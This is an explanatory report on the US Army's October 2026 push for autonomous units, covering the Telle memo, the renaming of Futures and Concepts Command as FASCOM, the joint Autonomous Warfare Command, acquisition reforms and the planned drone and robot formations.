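# The US Army's autonomous units and the AUSA 2026 meeting

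## What did the Army announce in October 2026, and why then?

In October 2026 the United States Army ordered a new command for drones and robots, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), and told its staff to design units around these machines. The order came in a memo dated 1 October. On 13 October the Army's top officer gave the first details in Washington at the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) annual meeting, which is part conference and part trade show. Drones and robotic systems filled the exhibition, according to Aviation Week's *The U.S. Army’s Ever-Expanding Push for Autonomy*.

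An autonomous unit is an Army unit organised around uncrewed systems (vehicles, aircraft or boats with nobody aboard) and machines that carry out some or all of a task without a person directing each step. The planned units will still include soldiers.

### From Quantico to the AUSA meeting

The announcements began on 30 September at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech called the "State of the Force". He spoke to junior leaders at pay grades E-6 and O-3, which in the Army are staff sergeants and captains. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the Pentagon's own release, lists six announcements, including an office of religious affairs, a new programme for officer cadets, and Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), a headquarters for drones and robots across all the armed services.

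Adam Telle, the acting secretary of the Army, signed his memo, "Army Autonomous Initiatives", the next day. It became public on 2 October through the news site Axios, where *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) set out the main directives. Telle ordered the creation of FASCOM, called for one official to take charge of buying autonomous systems, and asked for more drone and robotics specialists in the ranks. He also wrote that he was acting under guidance from Hegseth's speech, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). This explains when he signed the memo, though not why he treated the matter as urgent.

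For the next eleven days the Army said little about what FASCOM would be. Around midday on 13 October, Scanlon reported that nobody had yet said who would lead it, where it would sit or when it would start. An Army spokesman, Colonel Marty Meiners, promised specifics "at a future date". That afternoon General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, told the AUSA meeting that an existing headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, would become FASCOM. *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a three-star general would lead it and that its early work would be on systems for corps, the Army's largest field formations. The Army did not name the general.

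The "new command" in the headlines is an existing command with a new name and more responsibilities. Press reports took a while to settle on the name, and the headline *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) has a version that differs from the official one. All of these reports concern the same organisation.

On 14 October, the last day of the meeting, Hegseth sat on a panel at AUSA with the civilian heads of the military departments to discuss AUTOWARCOM. He said each service would set up its own command beneath the joint one, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

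### What AUSA is

AUSA is a private, non-profit association that supports the Army, and its members include soldiers, veterans and defence companies. It has no authority over the Army and cannot buy anything on its behalf. Its 2026 meeting ran from 12 to 14 October and drew industry officials, lawmakers and military personnel from around the world, according to Defense News' *Autonomy dominates the US Army’s 2026 conference in Washington* (2026).

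That guest list is the main reason the Army holds announcements until October. New units need money from lawmakers and machines from companies, and both groups attend the three-day meeting. In his speech, LaNeve told industry that "we are not walking away from modernization", which Sampson (2026), in *LaNeve to industry*, reads as an effort to reassure suppliers that the Army still wants what they are developing.

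Companies and foreign governments use the meeting in much the same way. *Army Redesignates Futures Command as Autonomy Command at AUSA 2026* (2026) reports that on the second day of the 2026 meeting, the Israeli firm IAI unveiled three air defence systems, the rocket-motor maker Avio signed an agreement with Lockheed Martin, and Poland's defence minister urged American companies to open facilities in Europe. The meeting is also a trade show, where companies display robots they hope to sell. A robot's presence there is not evidence that the Army has bought it or even tried it.

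### Who runs the Army, and how big its units are

The secretary of the Army is a civilian who heads the service and answers to the secretary of defense. The chief of staff, a four-star general, is the Army's senior officer, and the vice chief of staff is his deputy. In October 2026, Telle was acting secretary and LaNeve was acting chief of staff. Dan Driscoll was still secretary in May, so the names attached to the Army's drone projects change during the year. LaNeve had been Hegseth's senior military aide until President Trump picked him for vice chief in October 2025.

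A brigadier general wears one star, a major general two, a lieutenant general three and a full general four. The other commissioned officers, from colonel down to lieutenant, rank below the generals. Enlisted soldiers make up most of the Army. Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank between them and the commissioned officers. The units fit inside one another roughly as follows, though real numbers vary a good deal with the type of unit.

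| Unit | Approximate number of soldiers | Usual leader |
|---|---|---|
| Squad | 9 | Staff sergeant |
| Platoon | 20 to 40 | Lieutenant |
| Company | 100 to 200 | Captain |
| Battalion | 400 to 1,000 | Lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade | 3,000 to 5,000 | Colonel |
| Division | 10,000 to 15,000 | Major general (two stars) |
| Corps | 20,000 to 45,000 | Lieutenant general (three stars) |

The term "corps-level" matters in LaNeve's announcement because a corps directs several divisions and controls resources that no single division has enough of, such as the longest-range rockets. American soldiers already fly small drones in platoons and companies, but FASCOM's first assignment is with a far larger unit.

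An Army command such as FASCOM develops ideas, equipment or training within one service and does not normally direct battles. AUTOWARCOM is meant to be a combatant command, which directs the operations of forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of task.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

People in this field use "drone", "robotic", "unmanned" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably, and many machines at shows like AUSA are called "autonomous" even though a person mostly controls them with a joystick. Three ways of operating a machine are worth distinguishing.

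With remote control, a person steers the machine the whole time, watching a video feed and sending each turn and stop over a radio link or a cable. With automation, the machine follows a fixed procedure, such as an autopilot holding a set altitude, for as long as conditions stay within what its designers expected. With autonomy, software chooses how to carry out the task as the situation changes. For example, a person gives a vehicle a destination, and the vehicle finds a way around a fallen tree that was not on its map.

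One machine can do all of this in a single trip. A pilot might launch a drone by hand, let it fly to a set point on autopilot, and leave its software to search for vehicles there. For this reason, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, applies the word "autonomous" to functions. A system may be autonomous in some functions but not as a whole, so it is useful to ask any exhibitor which functions run by themselves, within what limits, and how operators enforce those limits in practice.

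Autonomous weapons are a narrower category. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. A boat that steers itself to shore with a load of ammunition would fall outside that definition. Much of what the Army ordered in October is closer to the boat, and the rules on weapons are separate from the question of whether a machine can drive itself.

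### AUTOWARCOM and Project Agincourt

FASCOM is the Army's part of a larger plan. The United States has eleven combatant commands, and Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) notes that the most recent addition was US Space Command in 2019. AUTOWARCOM would be another, under a four-star officer, and its purpose is to get cheap uncrewed systems built, bought and into use across all the services. Hegseth's target for establishing it is 1 October 2027. (The American government's financial year begins on 1 October, so both Telle's memo and Hegseth's target fall on the first day of one.)

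Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", Vincent reported from Quantico in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Normally the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines buy equipment and train people, and the combatant commands use what the services provide. A command with service-like authorities does some of its own buying and training. US Special Operations Command has worked this way for decades.

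A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the ground. Two people lead it and report directly to Hegseth. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader at Goldman Sachs, is chief executive, on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who has led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft, is chief operating officer. Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415, in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights in armour. The armour stands for expensive weapons and the longbow for cheap drones. (France won the war in the end, as Vincent points out.)

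They are supposed to try out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which units at the front get more of the money and more say over what to buy, and work with engineers who change the machines quickly as conditions change. In an open letter in October, West and Strasiser promised to measure success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution that industry can produce in quantity. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) also quotes them as warning that "urgency does not excuse imprecision".

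West and Strasiser gave more precise dates in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They set 4 December for sending instructions to the joint force and directing the services on careers in robotics, 31 December for conferring with Congress about the command's powers, and 7 January 2027 for nominating its first permanent commander. They want the command to reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027, meaning it can do a first, limited part of its job.

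Whether Congress will approve the new unified combatant command is uncertain. Such a command requires authorisation in law, according to Vincent, and the Pentagon did not have it when the memo went out. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let a headquarters start work, but Hegseth can only delegate powers he already has, and Congress would still have to vote to give the headquarters its own budget.

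The Army is less exposed to this. It is to contribute to the joint command, AUTOWARCOM, through its own component, FASCOM. But LaNeve could rename an Army headquarters and give it new tasks without waiting for the joint command to exist, and he did so almost a year before AUTOWARCOM's target date.

### Why the hurry

Telle's own explanation was mostly about bureaucracy. He told Demarest that Hegseth had made it clear that "we are done with the bureaucratic inertia holding back modernization". At Quantico, Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Both men were complaining about a purchasing system that takes years to deliver equipment that an enemy can learn to defeat in much less time.

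Their main evidence is the war in Ukraine. Demarest points to the success of drones there on the ground, in the air and on the water. Hegseth argued more specifically that no single type of drone wins wars and that militaries need a system built to adapt, which is why he wants to join buying to operations. If he is right, a large one-off purchase of today's best drone would not provide that ability to adapt, and there is a stronger case for changing organisations than for buying any particular machine.

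The war in Ukraine also shows why an army might want autonomy and not just more drones. Remote control depends on a link, and each side jams the other's links. The retired general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan argue in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that electronic warfare is cutting operators off from their machines. A drone that can finish its task alone is more useful when that happens. They also forecast that whole battalions of machines will coordinate without people, and that the side which waits for human approval will lose. That forecast is much more disputable than the jamming, which has been observed on the battlefield.

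Money was also a factor. AUTOWARCOM's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which refers to what each side spends to destroy or protect a given target. If a drone that costs a few thousand dollars can wreck a vehicle that costs several million, the side that owns the vehicles runs out of money first. The Army had already met this problem with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, its main uncrewed ground project, which it wound down because of cost and doubts that such a vehicle could survive small drones with explosive warheads. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* reports that the Army turned instead to machines cheap enough to lose in large numbers, which Gibbs, an Army official, called "trivial mass".

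The October memo departs considerably from an earlier U.S. Army plan for robotics, the *RAS Strategy*. The *RAS Strategy* proposed an "evolutionary" approach that would start by lightening the loads soldiers carry, move on to automated supply convoys, and reach uncrewed combat vehicles only in the far term. The memo puts combat vehicles and supply boats on the same list, for fielding by fiscal year 2028.

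The evidence from Iran is thinner. The 2026 war is the more recent of the two conflicts and the one that involved American forces directly, in a campaign called Operation Epic Fury. The Pentagon says that its Drone Dominance programme delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East in support of the campaign, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*. The delivery figure does not show how many of the machines American troops used or how well they worked.

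## What does the 1 October memo order, and who must carry it out?

In his memo, "Army Autonomous Initiatives", Adam Telle gave four instructions, each to a different official or office. Two went to civilian assistant secretaries who answer to him. The other two went to the vice chief of staff and a planning office on the Army staff, both on the military side. The table follows Scanlon's account of who is responsible for each instruction.

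| Instruction | Who must carry it out | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish FASCOM | Vice chief of staff | None | Its commander, location and start date |
| Work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six kinds of unit | The Army staff's force management office | No date, though the work is to go quickly | How many units, machines and soldiers |
| Name a portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy, and give priority to a list of systems | Assistant secretary for acquisition, logistics and technology | Systems in use no later than fiscal 2028; no date reported for the appointment | Who gets the job, and what happens to the autonomy office the Army already has |
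| Add drone and robotics specialists to "all applicable" units | Assistant secretary for manpower | None reported | Which units are applicable |

Accounts of the one firm deadline differ. Demarest, who saw the memo first, wrote that the Army was to focus on the priority systems "this fiscal year", which began the day Telle signed. Scanlon and the Army's press release, which the trade site Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted, give fiscal 2028 as the deadline for buying and fielding them. Both accounts can be right if the Army is to start now and finish by then. Fiscal 2028 ends on 30 September 2028, so the Army has at most two years.

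That is fast for military equipment, but neither the release nor the press accounts give a number of robots. "Fielding" could mean a handful of machines in one battalion or a full set for every unit of a given kind, so the Army could meet the deadline with very few.

The priority list of systems is for the people who buy equipment. It covers artillery, rockets and missiles (which the Army calls "fires"), combat vehicles, boats for resupply, machines that clear minefields and other obstacles, equipment for reconnaissance and targeting, and uncrewed machines that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft. A separate list, for the people who design the Army's organisation, covers aviation, armour, fires, sustainment (supply and repair), engineer and training units.

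The design work gets little press attention, but it affects whether units can keep using their robots. Every Army unit has an official document that sets out how many soldiers of each rank and speciality it should have, and what equipment. If a company receives ten robots that are not in its document, it has nobody assigned to run them or trained to repair them, and no regular claim on spare parts. Someone leaves another job to look after them, and when that person moves on, the robots tend to end up in storage. Rewriting the documents is slow, but it makes the robots a regular part of the unit rather than an experiment.

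The October statements leave it unclear whether the Army means to change existing units or build new ones. Scanlon describes the order as fitting autonomous systems into existing types of unit, but Lawrence reported that officials at AUSA said FASCOM would create "capability-based formations" for jobs such as long-range fires and obstacle breaching. The Army could do both, but a new unit needs soldiers, a headquarters and barracks, while an existing one mostly needs its soldiers to work differently.

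The personnel order expands authorisations, the Army's term for positions on paper, in two existing job codes, 15X for enlisted drone specialists and 390A for robotics warrant officers. The Army still has to train people to fill those positions. Congress also sets the size of the Army each year, so unless it raises the total, adding drone specialists will mean having fewer of some other kind of soldier, and the Army has not said which.

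### What FASCOM inherits

Telle ordered the vice chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, to establish FASCOM. LaNeve was also acting chief, but an Army release about new warfighting guidance, which Soldier Systems carried on 8 October, still lists him as vice chief. So LaNeve both received the order and carried it out, by renaming Futures and Concepts Command. Sampson reported that the change had already been made.

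FASCOM takes over at least three subordinate organisations, which Lawrence names. Combat Capabilities Development Command runs the Army's research laboratories and engineering centres. Joint Modernization Command tests new equipment and ideas in large field exercises. Medical Research and Development Command works on vaccines and wound treatment, among other things. Medical research is an odd fit for a command for autonomous systems, which suggests that LaNeve took over the old headquarters whole rather than selecting only the parts that deal with robots.

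None of the three is a fighting unit, so FASCOM's relation to AUTOWARCOM is a little puzzling. Myers describes FASCOM as the Army's component under the joint command. In an ordinary combatant command, a service's component is the headquarters that supplies and manages that service's forces, but FASCOM has mostly laboratories and test staff, and few forces. It may suit AUTOWARCOM better than it would suit other joint commands, because Hegseth wants AUTOWARCOM to do some of its own buying and training. Lawrence also mentions "FASCOM-supported experimental units", which will receive some of the Army's first robotics warrant officers. That support doesn't mean FASCOM commands the units, and the Army has not said who would send them to war.

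The chain of command above FASCOM is also unsettled. Its predecessor belonged to a larger Army headquarters, Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), and Lawrence did not report whether FASCOM will stay there. If it does, its commander will report to the chief of staff through another general, and perhaps also to a joint commander once AUTOWARCOM exists.

LaNeve's announcement also made Fort Rucker in Alabama, where the Army trains its helicopter pilots, the "UAS Autonomy Center of Excellence" (UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft systems). An Army centre of excellence usually trains people in a speciality and writes the manuals for it. The designation does not make Fort Rucker the headquarters of FASCOM.

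Lieutenant General Michael McCurry was commanding Futures and Concepts Command when LaNeve renamed it, and the Army did not say whether he would keep the job. No title in the list of U.S. Army (2026) press releases up to 29 October names a commander for FASCOM or gives an activation date. The omission may mean little, since the previous command held its activation ceremony about four months after it was formally established.

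### How much of it is new

The Army previously set up a headquarters to speed up its modernisation in late summer 2018, when it created Army Futures Command, a four-star organisation in central Austin, Texas. It hoped to benefit from the city's technology companies. The command's main job, according to Military Times' *Inside the US Army’s new modernization mega command* (2025), was to develop requirements quickly. A requirement is the Army's formal statement of what new equipment must be able to do, and a large purchase normally cannot start without one.

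The U.S. Army (2018) promised that Futures Command would deliver technology to soldiers "faster than ever". The command was to include an organisation called Futures and Concepts, which would identify and prioritise the Army's needs. FASCOM descends from that organisation, and in 2026 Telle made much the same promise, to get "cutting-edge technology into the hands of Soldiers".

Futures Command lasted seven years. In May 2025 the Army's leaders decided to merge it with Training and Doctrine Command, which trained soldiers and wrote the manuals they fought by. *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025) explained the wider reorganisation, which included the merger, to the troops. Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, and General Randy George, then its chief of staff, wanted a "leaner, more lethal force", partly because autonomous systems were getting deadlier and cheaper. A week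 later George announced the merged command's name, Transformation and Training Command, at a congressional hearing, according to Army Times' *Army names newly combined futures and training command*.

Within the merged command, Futures and Concepts rose from a center to a full command. *Army marks elevation of Futures and Concepts to full command* (Army Times, 2026) dates its activation order to October 2025. The ceremony took place at Fort Eustis, Virginia, on 12 February 2026. A photograph in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* (Borgeson, 2026) shows McCurry unfurling the flag of the new command, which was renamed within eight months.

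FASCOM's three-star rank is less impressive than it sounded in October. McCurry was already a three-star general, so FASCOM has the same rank as the command it replaces, and one star fewer than Futures Command had in 2018.

The work is not all new either. Futures and Concepts Command had the job of deciding how future units would be organised, what they would need and how they would fight, which is close to what LaNeve now wants from FASCOM. It also had long experience with experiments. Its U.S. Army page lists several from early 2024, including Project Convergence Capstone 4, which involved the other services and allied countries.

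LaNeve added a definite assignment, to develop autonomous units for a corps, and the link to AUTOWARCOM. He also set a very wide scope, telling the meeting that "this goes beyond drones" and that FASCOM would work on ideas for "all warfighting functions", the Army's phrase for everything from intelligence to supply. A headquarters with a remit that wide can end up doing the same work as before under a new title. The best sign of a real change would be people and money moving from its other work to autonomy, but the October announcements gave no figures for either.

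### One official to buy autonomous systems

FASCOM decides what Army units need, while the assistant secretary for acquisition, in a separate organisation, is responsible for buying it. Telle ordered the assistant secretary to create a new post, the portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy.

Portfolio acquisition executives are a recent creation. Until 2025 the Army bought equipment through a larger number of program executive offices, each responsible for one family of products, such as aircraft or soldiers' personal gear. The reform grouped these offices into six portfolios. The portfolio for ground manoeuvre combined three of them, which had handled soldiers' equipment, support vehicles and other support gear, and tanks and similar armoured vehicles. The U.S. Army says in *The Army’s 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities* that the purpose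 is to coordinate money and priorities better across related programmes. With one official over all three areas, the Army can weigh a new truck against a new tank without separate offices having to negotiate.

There is little evidence yet on whether the reform works. Marino (2026), in *From Reform To Results*, writes that it is "beginning to show tangible results", but this is the Army's own assessment, published on its website only months after the change.

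Autonomy fits awkwardly into this system because the portfolios are organised by type of equipment, and almost any equipment, such as a supply truck, can be made autonomous. Telle's solution is to give the new executive sole authority over buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. That authority is clear enough for a machine designed to run without a crew, but much less clear for an existing vehicle fitted with a self-driving kit. The Army has not yet explained where the new executive's authority would end and the ground vehicle executive's would begin. A Pentagon-wide office also has a role, because the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes it the "single joint integrator" for all such programmes.

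The memo also came too late to shape the budget request for fiscal 2027, which the government had drawn up well before Telle signed it on the first day of that fiscal year. The Army can first account for the memo in its request for fiscal 2028, the same year the systems must be in use. Until then, the new executive will mostly be working with money that the Army requested for other plans.

### The autonomy office that already exists

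Before the memo, the Army already had an office for buying autonomy, the Capability Program Executive for Mission Autonomy (CPE Mission Autonomy). A capability program executive ranks below a portfolio acquisition executive and manages one part of a portfolio. The photograph in DVIDS's *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy* (2026) shows Major General Clair Gill handing the office's charter to Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 27 February 2026.

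The position of Gibbs's autonomy office within the Army has been a problem from the start. When the Army first set out its new portfolios in late 2025, it put the office under Gill, who was in charge of buying aircraft. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Miller, an adviser to the Army's leaders, as saying that the choice had nothing to do with the mission and was for the "care and feeding of the officers". He said most of the office's work would be on ground vehicles. In July 2026 the Army moved the office to another portfolio, Layered Protection and Integration (Smith, 2026). Three months later, Telle ordered a separate portfolio for autonomy. That would be the obvious place for the office, and its third portfolio in a year, but Scanlon notes that neither the memo nor the press release says whether the office will move.

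Miller also said in 2025 that the Army would concentrate on separate missions: autonomous breaching, reconnaissance, strike and fires. Most of those missions reappear in Telle's memo ten months later. The memo therefore largely kept the Army's existing plans for what to buy, but added a deadline and made a more senior official answerable for them.

Gibbs's office is organised around integration, which means getting machines from different makers to work with each other and with the Army's networks. Robots often arrive with their own controllers, radios and software. In the past, the unit that received them had to make it all work, usually with soldiers who had other jobs. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the office was founded on the premise that units should never have to do this again. Some of its teams are aligned to divisions, which fits that premise because a team that knows a division's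 radios and vehicles can find problems before the machines reach the soldiers. Other teams work with the rest of the buying organisation. At the ceremony in February, Gill said they would deal with "every portfolio in our Army", according to the U.S. Army account.

The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), the office's own briefing, shows that much of what the office wants to build is shared equipment rather than individual robots: one type of controller for many machines, a network that connects robots to the Army's new command software, payloads that soldiers can swap between vehicles, and a way to send software updates to machines near the front. The purpose is to avoid paying for the same thing again with every new robot.

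The briefing uses an example from artillery to show how the parts would connect. A drone or ground robot detects a possible target and identifies it. It sends the location, precise enough to aim at, to the software that Army artillery units use to manage their fire. Guns or a loitering munition (a small drone that carries a warhead and circles until it has something to hit) then attack the target. The robot may be quite ordinary. Most of the difficulty is in passing on the data, which must arrive in a form that the artillery software accepts, over a radio link that still works. The briefing describes an aim and does not report that any unit has done this with the office's equipment.

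### From selection to purchase

A company can pass two rounds of a government competition without selling anything. In GroundBreaker 1, a government demonstration of ground robots that was running in October 2026, companies first submitted a written brief. Those that passed could bring a machine to a live demonstration at Camp Grafton, North Dakota, scheduled for 19 to 23 October. A company that did well there might then be invited to submit a full proposal for a prototype contract. One firm, BLADE, announced in a press release carried by Soldier Systems that the government had selected its Hunter WOLF vehicle, but this selection was only for the live demonstration.

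BLADE lists carrying supplies and evacuating casualties among the Hunter WOLF's uses. A robot could do both between the point where trucks have to stop and the fighting. Infantry usually cover that stretch on foot, carrying water, ammunition and batteries forward and casualties back. A stretcher can take four people to carry, so one wounded soldier may remove five from the fight, and small drones have made the walk more dangerous. A robot for this job needs to carry a heavy load over rough ground without getting stuck, but it does not need a weapon or much intelligence.

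Gibbs's office favours "set-based design" for its own purchases, according to its briefing. In this engineering method, the buyer keeps several designs in contention and drops the weaker ones as test results come in. This costs more at the start than choosing one design on paper, but it makes the Army less likely to discover a serious fault after committing to a single supplier.

Companies often pay for the early work themselves. In September 2026 the Army picked three contractors to develop a system that lays networked mines and similar obstacles without soldiers nearby. One of them, General Dynamics Mission Systems, said it had paid to develop its own design into a working prototype before it won the award. Large firms can afford this more easily than small ones, which matters if the Army wants new suppliers.

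Telle's four instructions would all apply if the Army decided, for example, to buy large numbers of one robot to carry supplies for the infantry. FASCOM would work out how many robots an infantry company needs and how it should use them. A portfolio acquisition executive would find the money and sign a production contract. The force management office would add the robots to the company's official list of equipment, and the assistant secretary for manpower would add a position for someone to maintain them. The Army picked its three mine-laying contractors without any of the new arrangements, so it evidently doesn't need them to start a purchase. They matter more later, when hundreds of machines need funding, drivers and spare parts.

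It is uncertain whether the memo covers such a robot. The published list of priority systems includes resupply by boat but not by ground robot, and infantry is not among the six kinds of unit that Telle named. But he wrote "at least six", so the force management office can add infantry.

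## What are the autonomous units, and what would each one do?

At the AUSA meeting, the Army named six kinds of autonomous unit for FASCOM to develop: fires, watercraft, armoured reconnaissance, breaching, helicopters paired with drones, and aerial surveillance. None appears to exist yet. Lawrence reported officials as saying that FASCOM will create such formations, although the headline of Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) is in the present tense.

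Lawrence's account and the Army's release on the memo give no sizes, equipment lists or start dates for the units. The fiscal 2028 deadline applies to the machines, which the Army can give to an existing battalion without forming a new unit. No title on the U.S. Army's list of press releases mentions the activation of an autonomous unit, though on 24 November the newest entry was from 29 October. This is only moderate evidence that none has been activated, because a post can activate a small unit with a local ceremony and no national release.

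### How the AUSA list differs from the memo's

Soldier Systems carried the two lists in Telle's memo. Twelve days after the memo, the AUSA announcement added two more, one of the six corps-level units and one of "capability-based formations." The table matches the four lists by subject, but some of the matches are loose.

| Memo: kinds of unit | Memo: priority systems | AUSA: corps-level units | AUSA: capability-based formations |
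|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Autonomous fires | Autonomous fires | Long-range fires |
| Armour | Combat vehicles | Armoured reconnaissance | Tanks |
| Sustainment | Resupply by watercraft | Watercraft | Logistics |
| Engineer | Breaching | Breaching | Obstacle breaching |
| Aviation | Crewed-uncrewed teaming; reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition | Crewed-uncrewed helicopter teams; aerial surveillance | – |
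| Training | – | – | – |
| – | – | – | Protection |

The six corps-level units match the memo's list of systems more closely than its list of units. Each corresponds to a system Telle wanted to buy, including the boats. This suggests that the Army started with the machines it expected to have and then named units to use them. That is practical with two years to meet the deadline, but it risks shaping a unit around whatever is on sale.

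Training units are missing from both AUSA lists, although Fort Rucker's new role may include some of their work. "Protection" is new. The Army uses the word for defending its own forces, especially against aircraft, missiles and drones. "Tanks" could mean tanks without crews or ordinary tanks with robots alongside.

The logistics formation could also include ground supply robots, which the Army is developing even though the memo's priority list leaves them out. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts* names five firms the Army chose to work on uncrewed supply vehicles under "Project Sustainment": AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, Stratom and HDT Robotics, which makes the Hunter WOLF.

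### "Capability-based" and "experimental"

Lawrence quotes the phrase "capability-based formations" without defining it. Most Army units are organized around a branch and its main equipment. A tank battalion, for example, has to borrow engineers and artillery from other units to cross a minefield. A capability-based unit would presumably have most of what it needs for one job.

Gibbs, the head of the autonomy office, had described something similar in the spring. According to Breaking Defense's *Army’s autonomy office looks beyond drone, robot platforms to ‘packages of capability’* (2026), he wanted to combine drones and robots into packages that commanders could assign by mission, starting with combat engineering, fires and logistics. A breaching package, for example, might contain scout drones, smoke drones, a mine-clearing vehicle, the radios that connect them and the people who keep them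 working. Such a unit would have little to do when nobody needs a breach, which is a reason to keep a few centrally and lend them out.

An experimental unit tests equipment and ways of organising with real soldiers before the Army settles on a permanent design. Some of the work is done earlier, on paper. The U.S. Army's *CDF 26 Furthers Army Fires Transformation* describes an experiment on corps artillery in which observers recorded data on set questions for Futures and Concepts Command to assess. The results inform recommendations on matters from manuals and training to buildings for "conceptual formations". The experimental units that FASCOM supports could test such ideas in the field.

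If the new units are experimental in this sense, the missing numbers are less suspicious, because the Army may not know how many robots a breaching company needs. Finding out would be a large part of the units' purpose, and the Army could redesign or disband any of them after a year or two.

The autonomy office's division-aligned "mission teams" are small groups of acquisition staff who would not fight. They are separate from the new units, though the two are easy to confuse. According to the office's U.S. Army briefing, the teams define what a unit needs, run experiments with it and look for useful technology. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that one team works with the 1st Cavalry Division on reconnaissance, screening, breaching and laying obstacles, and another works with the 4th Infantry Division on finding targets and directing fire.

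### Why the corps comes first

A corps-level unit answers to the corps commander, who can lend it to whichever division needs it most. It need not be large and could be a company of a hundred soldiers.

The Army's recent history suggests a reason for starting at this level, though Lawrence's account doesn't give one. During the Cold War the Army expected to fight in divisions and corps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it took that structure apart and reorganised around brigades, as retired lieutenant general Thomas Spoehr told Army Times. Brigades suited the long campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, where units rotated in and out. A war against another large army would again need headquarters that can direct several divisions at once, and the corps have had to relearn how to do that. In 2025 DefenseScoop reported from Fort Irwin, California, that XVIII Airborne Corps was getting its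 first chance to practise deploying as a unit while experimenting with new communications equipment.

The corps also already have soldiers who do some of these jobs. I Corps has a rocket artillery brigade and XVIII Airborne Corps has an engineer brigade, so a new autonomous unit could join people who know the work. Another likely reason is that robots and technicians are scarce. The active Army has four corps and around thirty combat brigades, so one experimental unit per corps takes far fewer of both than one per brigade.

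One argument against corps control is that corps headquarters sit well behind the front. If a three-star general controls the experimental robots, the platoons that would depend on them may have trouble getting their complaints heard. Much of the improvement in drones in Ukraine has come from small units that changed their machines as the enemy adapted.

### Autonomous fires

Much of a corps' long-range firepower comes from HIMARS, a truck with a rocket launcher on the back and a crew of three. The crew hides, waits for orders, drives to a firing point and launches up to six rockets. It then leaves quickly, because the launch gives away its position, and reloads. Sometimes a transport aircraft carries the launcher to a distant airfield for a quick attack. The U.S. Army's *I Corps validates multi-domain fires during Operation Courage Lethality* describes an exercise in which I Corps' 17th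 Field Artillery Brigade practised such a mission, called a "rapid infiltration". The exercise involved units from Alaska to Australia.

An autonomous launcher could do most of the driving, waiting and reloading. At AUSA's 2025 meeting, the truck maker Oshkosh Defense showed a launcher that can operate with or without a crew, built on a truck already in production. Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025 news* (2025) lists remote operation and automated resupply among the launcher's features. The U.S. Army's *Army developing new iterations of autonomous missile launcher*, which dates from the time of Army Futures Command, covers the Army's own project.

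Software could also shorten the wait for a target. The mission team working with the 4th Infantry Division is trying to get a drone's software to draft the "call for fire", the fixed-format message an observer uses to describe a target to the artillery.

Someone still has to decide whether the target is worth a rocket, check that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, and authorise the launch. People outside the truck do most of this work, so it remains when the crew is removed. Soldiers would also have to bring up ammunition and repair and guard the launchers. A crewless launcher can hide in a wood for days, but an enemy patrol could still find it.

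### Watercraft

The Army has a fleet of landing craft and cargo vessels, which carry vehicles and containers to places without a working port. The larger ones sail with a crew of a dozen or more soldiers. In a war in the Pacific, they would spend days crossing open water within reach of enemy missiles. The Army staff's logistics office expects an enemy to attack supply lines at sea "from day one", according to the U.S. Army's *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft* (2026).

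The Pentagon is seeking an uncrewed supply boat. Defence Blog's *Pentagon wants dozens of robot cargo boats* reports that it must navigate without human direction, carry at least two 20-foot shipping containers, and make a round trip of 1,600 nautical miles in moderate to rough seas. Each leg would be about the straight-line distance from Okinawa to Manila. The Pentagon gives no exact fleet size but says the military may need dozens of boats or more, quickly.

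At ten knots, the full trip takes almost a week. Keeping the equipment working that long is probably harder than steering, because there is no crew aboard to clear a blocked fuel filter or secure a loose container before the vessel reaches a port.

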